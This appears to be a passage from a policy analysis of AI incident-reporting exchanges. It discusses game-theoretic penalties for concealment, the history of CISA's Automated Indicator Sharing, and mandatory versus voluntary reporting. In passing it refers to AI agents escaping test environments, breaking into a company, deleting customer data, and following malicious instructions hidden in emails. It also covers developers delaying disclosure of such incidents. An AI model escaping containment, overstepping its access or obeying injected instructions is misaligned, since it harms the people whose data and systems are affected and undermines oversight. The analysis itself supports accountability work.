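Naghizadeh and Liu studied firms that share information repeatedly but can't be sure whether the others are being honest. Suppose an outside assessor, such as a research group, publishes its opinion of whether each of two firms is reporting everything. The assessor catches a silent firm with probability α and wrongly suspects an honest one with probability ε.

If the assessor suspects only one of the firms, that firm must lose some of its future benefits, and the other gains by the same amount. When the two firms are treated alike, the researchers' formula for the size of this penalty simplifies to

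c/(α − ε)

With c = 2, the penalty must be 2.5 if an assessor catches 90% of silent firms and wrongly suspects 10% of honest ones. It must be 10 if those rates are 60% and 40%. A penalty of 10 is impossible at w = 0.5, because the firm's whole future in the arrangement is worth at most 3. Poor monitoring can therefore cause an exchange to fail even though it would work well if members could see what the others were doing.

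Firms can do without an assessor if there are more than two of them and they tell one another whom they suspect. The rules must ensure that a firm can't gain by accusing another. Either arrangement will sometimes penalize honest firms by mistake. The researchers also assume that monitoring is free, and they don't specify exactly how patient firms must be when monitoring is inaccurate.

Anyone assessing AI developers would probably need access to their logs. An assessor who could only test the finished product might find an unreported jailbreak, but would not see that an agent had nearly escaped from a test environment months earlier.

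### Where AI developers differ

Most of this work describes similar firms exchanging similar information. The hospital and the developer of its model are in very different positions, because the hospital knows how its assistant was set up and only the developer can change the model. Their costs of sharing may also differ greatly. Suppose a developer's agent has broken into another company. If admitting this would cost the developer 6 and reports from others are worth 5 to it, c/b is greater than 1, so no amount of patience would make sharing worthwhile. Only a lower cost, a larger reward or a legal duty could change the decision.

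The effect of one company's incident on its rivals is also harder to predict in AI. If one developer's agent deletes a customer's data, competitors may gain customers, or businesses may become wary of every agent on the market. In the second case, competitors would benefit from helping the developer prevent the failure. The reported cooperation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against companies that copy their models fits this pattern, since all three face the same threat.

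Gal-Or and Ghose's optimism about sharing may not carry over to AI. Customers can't see what passes through a confidential exchange, and they might be alarmed to learn that developers regularly share reports of runaway agents. The Frontier Model Forum, which consists of very large companies, fits Gal-Or and Ghose's finding about large firms, but this is weak evidence because the Forum recruits advanced developers and few small companies qualify.

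A warning about an attack on AI agents may lead its recipient to spend more on security, which could favor sharing. For example, a bank that reads about hidden text in emails may buy a filter it had never considered. If the bank also shares what it learns, the company that sent the warning benefits from the bank's extra spending, and that benefit can cover the cost of sharing. The incentive is reversed in the model by Gordon and colleagues, who assume that a warning lets its recipient spend less and call the opposite case unrealistic. Extra spending seems most likely while companies are still finding out which defenses their agents need.

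### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, opened in 2016. Companies, government bodies and ISACs can use it to send and receive indicators and defensive measures in a machine-readable format. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) reviews it every two years. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

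| Year | Participants | Items shared, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The program had problems even while it was growing. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), which covered 2017 and 2018, found that few participants were sending indicators to the agency and that the information needed more context to be useful. DHS OIG (2022) reported further growth in 2019 and 2020 but again little progress on quality. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015 cyber* (2024) reported that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats.

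The inspector general's 2024 review found that between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in AIS fell by more than half and the number of indicators fell by 93%. According to an explanation quoted in The Washington Times (2024), the number of indicators dropped because one important federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped sharing over security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The Record reported that participation fell for other reasons, including the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

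The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on one contributor. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. Its contributions brought the total close to its 2020 peak, although the program had lost 65% of its participants.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, it cost roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. More organizations benefit than participate, because some participants are ISACs that serve many members. It is hard to tell how much they benefit, because the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who disliked it may have been less likely to reply.

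Official reviews also tend to measure whether an agency has followed the law, and an agency can have good procedures without stopping any attacks. For example, DOE OIG's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) is one of a series of reviews that Congress requires on whether agencies' policies and procedures are adequate.

### Overlap and delay in threat feeds

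Companies can also subscribe to feeds of indicators, some free and some expensive. In 2019 Vector Guo Li and colleagues compared dozens of feeds in *Reading the Tea Leaves* and found that most had few entries in common. A year later Xander Bouwman and colleagues examined two leading paid services in *A Different Cup of TI?*. Even for 22 hacking groups that both services tracked, the services' indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When the same indicator appeared in both, one service listed it an average of a month after the other.

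Low overlap can be a reason to share, since each provider apparently sees things that the others miss. It also suggests that even two good sources together may miss most of what attackers do. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage. An AI exchange might therefore help its members more by sharing ten well-explained reports than by sharing a thousand malicious prompts.

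The comparison with AI exchanges is imperfect, partly because a month's delay matters less for a technique than for an internet address. An indicator also takes little effort to send and rarely embarrasses anyone, while an AI incident report may take days to write and reveal a company's mistakes. If organizations gradually left a free service that asked only for indicators, an exchange that asks for full incident reports could have more trouble keeping them.

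Each AI report may be more useful, though, because many companies use the same few models. AIS also gave its participants little reason to feel responsible for one another. A small group whose members know who contributes could do better, even if it shares fewer items.

An AI exchange can learn from how Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) measured its performance. The number of reports is misleading if one member sends most of them. It would help to publish the number of contributors, the largest contributor's share of reports, and how many recipients changed something after reading a report.

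### Admission fees and minimum contributions

MITRE's exchange considers an organization for membership once it has submitted an incident. IT Brew's account mentions no duty to submit another, though MITRE's agreements with members may contain one. If they don't, the rule rewards only the first report. The hospital would lose 2 once and could then receive other members' reports for years. If every member submitted only one report, an exchange with 40 members would receive 40 reports, and any more would have to come from new members.

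MITRE could fix this by letting membership lapse after, say, two years without a contribution. A member that doesn't contribute would then risk losing future benefits, while the others could continue as before. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, already requires members to keep contributing a minimum amount.

*As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) describes the alliance from one member's side. Brown's company, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week. In return it receives other members' indicators and some of their research before publication, which gives its analysts a head start. Brown was writing on the alliance's own blog, and his company helps steer the alliance, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, his description shows why the arrangement suits security companies. They already collect indicators in their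 ordinary work, so sharing them takes little extra effort, and they would not want to lose early access to research.

A hospital might have one AI incident in three years. A quota for incident reports would penalize it for being secure or encourage it to submit trivial ones. An AI exchange could instead accept other contributions that are useful to members, such as the results of trying an attack reported by someone else on the hospital's own assistant, or a statement that the hospital had searched its logs for that attack and found nothing. Someone would have to judge the quality of these contributions, however, or members could meet the requirement with careless tests.

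Gordon and colleagues proposed a more radical solution, in which the exchange charges each member for the other members' losses. Suppose hospitals A and B are members, and B would have a 5% chance of losing $1 million in a breach if both shared fully and spent the right amount on security. The exchange pays A $50,000, B's expected loss, and charges A $1 million if B suffers the breach. A then has the same interest in preventing B's losses as in preventing its own, and if A does its part, the payments and charges cancel out on average.

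This works in the model, where the exchange can verify every loss and everyone knows how spending affects the chance of a breach. Nobody can reliably estimate those chances for AI agents. A hospital's board also seems unlikely to join an exchange that could bill it $1 million because a competitor's AI assistant followed malicious instructions in an email.

### Legal immunity

The history of AIS suggests that legal protection isn't enough to keep organizations sharing. The program lost nearly two-thirds of its participants from 2020 to 2024, even though CISA 2015 was in force throughout. But recruitment was poor, some organizations may have moved to other services, and the decline might have been steeper without the act.

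The free-rider model supports the same conclusion. If the risk of lawsuits accounts for 0.5 of the reporting cost of 2, removing that risk lowers the cost to 1.5. The weight an organization must place on the future for sharing to be worthwhile then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so more organizations would share in a lasting arrangement. In a single exchange, silence would still be the better choice because the reporting cost would remain above zero.

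Pilots' immunity is stronger than the protection CISA 2015 gives companies because it can spare pilots a penalty for the mistake they report. A pilot may therefore gain from reporting even if nobody else does. CISA 2015 does not protect companies from penalties for the incident itself.

### Compulsory reporting beside a voluntary channel

A government can also make silence expensive. If a regulator has a probability q of discovering a hidden incident and imposes a fine F, reporting pays whenever

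qF ≥ c

With c = 2 and a 10% chance of discovery, the fine has to be at least 20. A lower chance of discovery requires a larger fine, and at some point courts or lawmakers may consider it unfair. Naghizadeh and Liu cite research by Laube and Böhme, who found that compulsory reporting with audits and penalties improves overall welfare only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs and strong links between the firms' security. The links are probably strong in AI, because so many companies depend on the same models, but disclosure can be very costly.

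Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. They wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The examples in this table apply their proposal to the earlier cases.

| Channel | Who reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Organizations that the law names, for incidents that it defines | The hospital's assistant sends 212 patients' details to an outsider |
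| Voluntary | People and organizations with something useful to add | A firewall stops the insurer's assistant from leaking claims |
| Citizen | Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs | A patient receives someone else's appointment details from a chatbot |

All reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association, and include the same basic information. A separate board would investigate the most serious incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. Dixon and Frase also suggest recording technical data automatically, so that investigators don't have to rely on what people remember or choose to tell them.

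Their most striking evidence comes from New York hospitals, where the state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state, or about one for every 63 in the compulsory system. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions, because the voluntary system concentrated on events that caused death or severe harm, but the definitions would have to differ very widely to explain all of it.

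Evidence from road safety that mandatory reporting reveals more incidents is less convincing. The US road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered companies to report such crashes in 2021, it recorded 522 involving automated driving systems in less than two years. But the 42 were investigations while the 522 were reports, and more of these vehicles were on the road by then.

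More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. New York used its data to write new procedures for preventing operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. These errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though with numbers this small, some of the drop could be chance.

Compulsory reporting also has drawbacks. More than half of US states require hospitals to report serious events, but they define those events differently, so their figures are hard to combine. AI reporting laws could have the same problem if each state or regulator wrote its own list of reportable incidents. Companies may also have lawyers write the shortest report that satisfies the law, leaving out the doubts and guesses that would help an engineer.

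A voluntary channel could collect those details, as well as near misses that fall outside the legal definition. For that to work, employees need to trust that their candid accounts won't reach the officials who enforce the compulsory rules. Dixon and Frase require the recipient to be independent of the reporting company, but an agency could meet that requirement and still have the power to fine the company. Aviation avoids the problem by sending accident reports to investigators and voluntary reports to NASA. A reporting system for AI incidents would benefit from the same separation.

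### Late disclosure in 2026

CNA reported late disclosures by developers whose agents had escaped from test environments. The free-rider model would predict this delay, since admitting such an incident harms the developer and outsiders may never notice it.

A long delay before disclosure can mean that a company withheld information, or that it discovered the incident late. Suppose two developers each disclose an incident 60 days after it happened. The first discovered its incident on day 58 and spent two days preparing an announcement. The second discovered its incident on day 3 and said nothing for 57 days. Legal protection or a reporting deadline might have led the second developer to disclose sooner, but the first needed better monitoring of its own agents.

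OpenAI appears to have announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in about a day after recognizing it, so late discovery seems to explain most of the delay. When researchers reveal an incident before the developer does, it is more likely that the developer concealed it, though the researchers may have noticed it first. A developer may also have a good reason to wait, such as warning the victims privately or fixing a flaw that others could exploit.

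To distinguish these cases, an exchange should record when the incident happened and when the developer discovered it, told the people affected, and told the public. The date of discovery is the easiest to misstate, because often only the developer knows it. An outside assessor could check it against internal alerts and messages, which would show when an employee first reported the problem.
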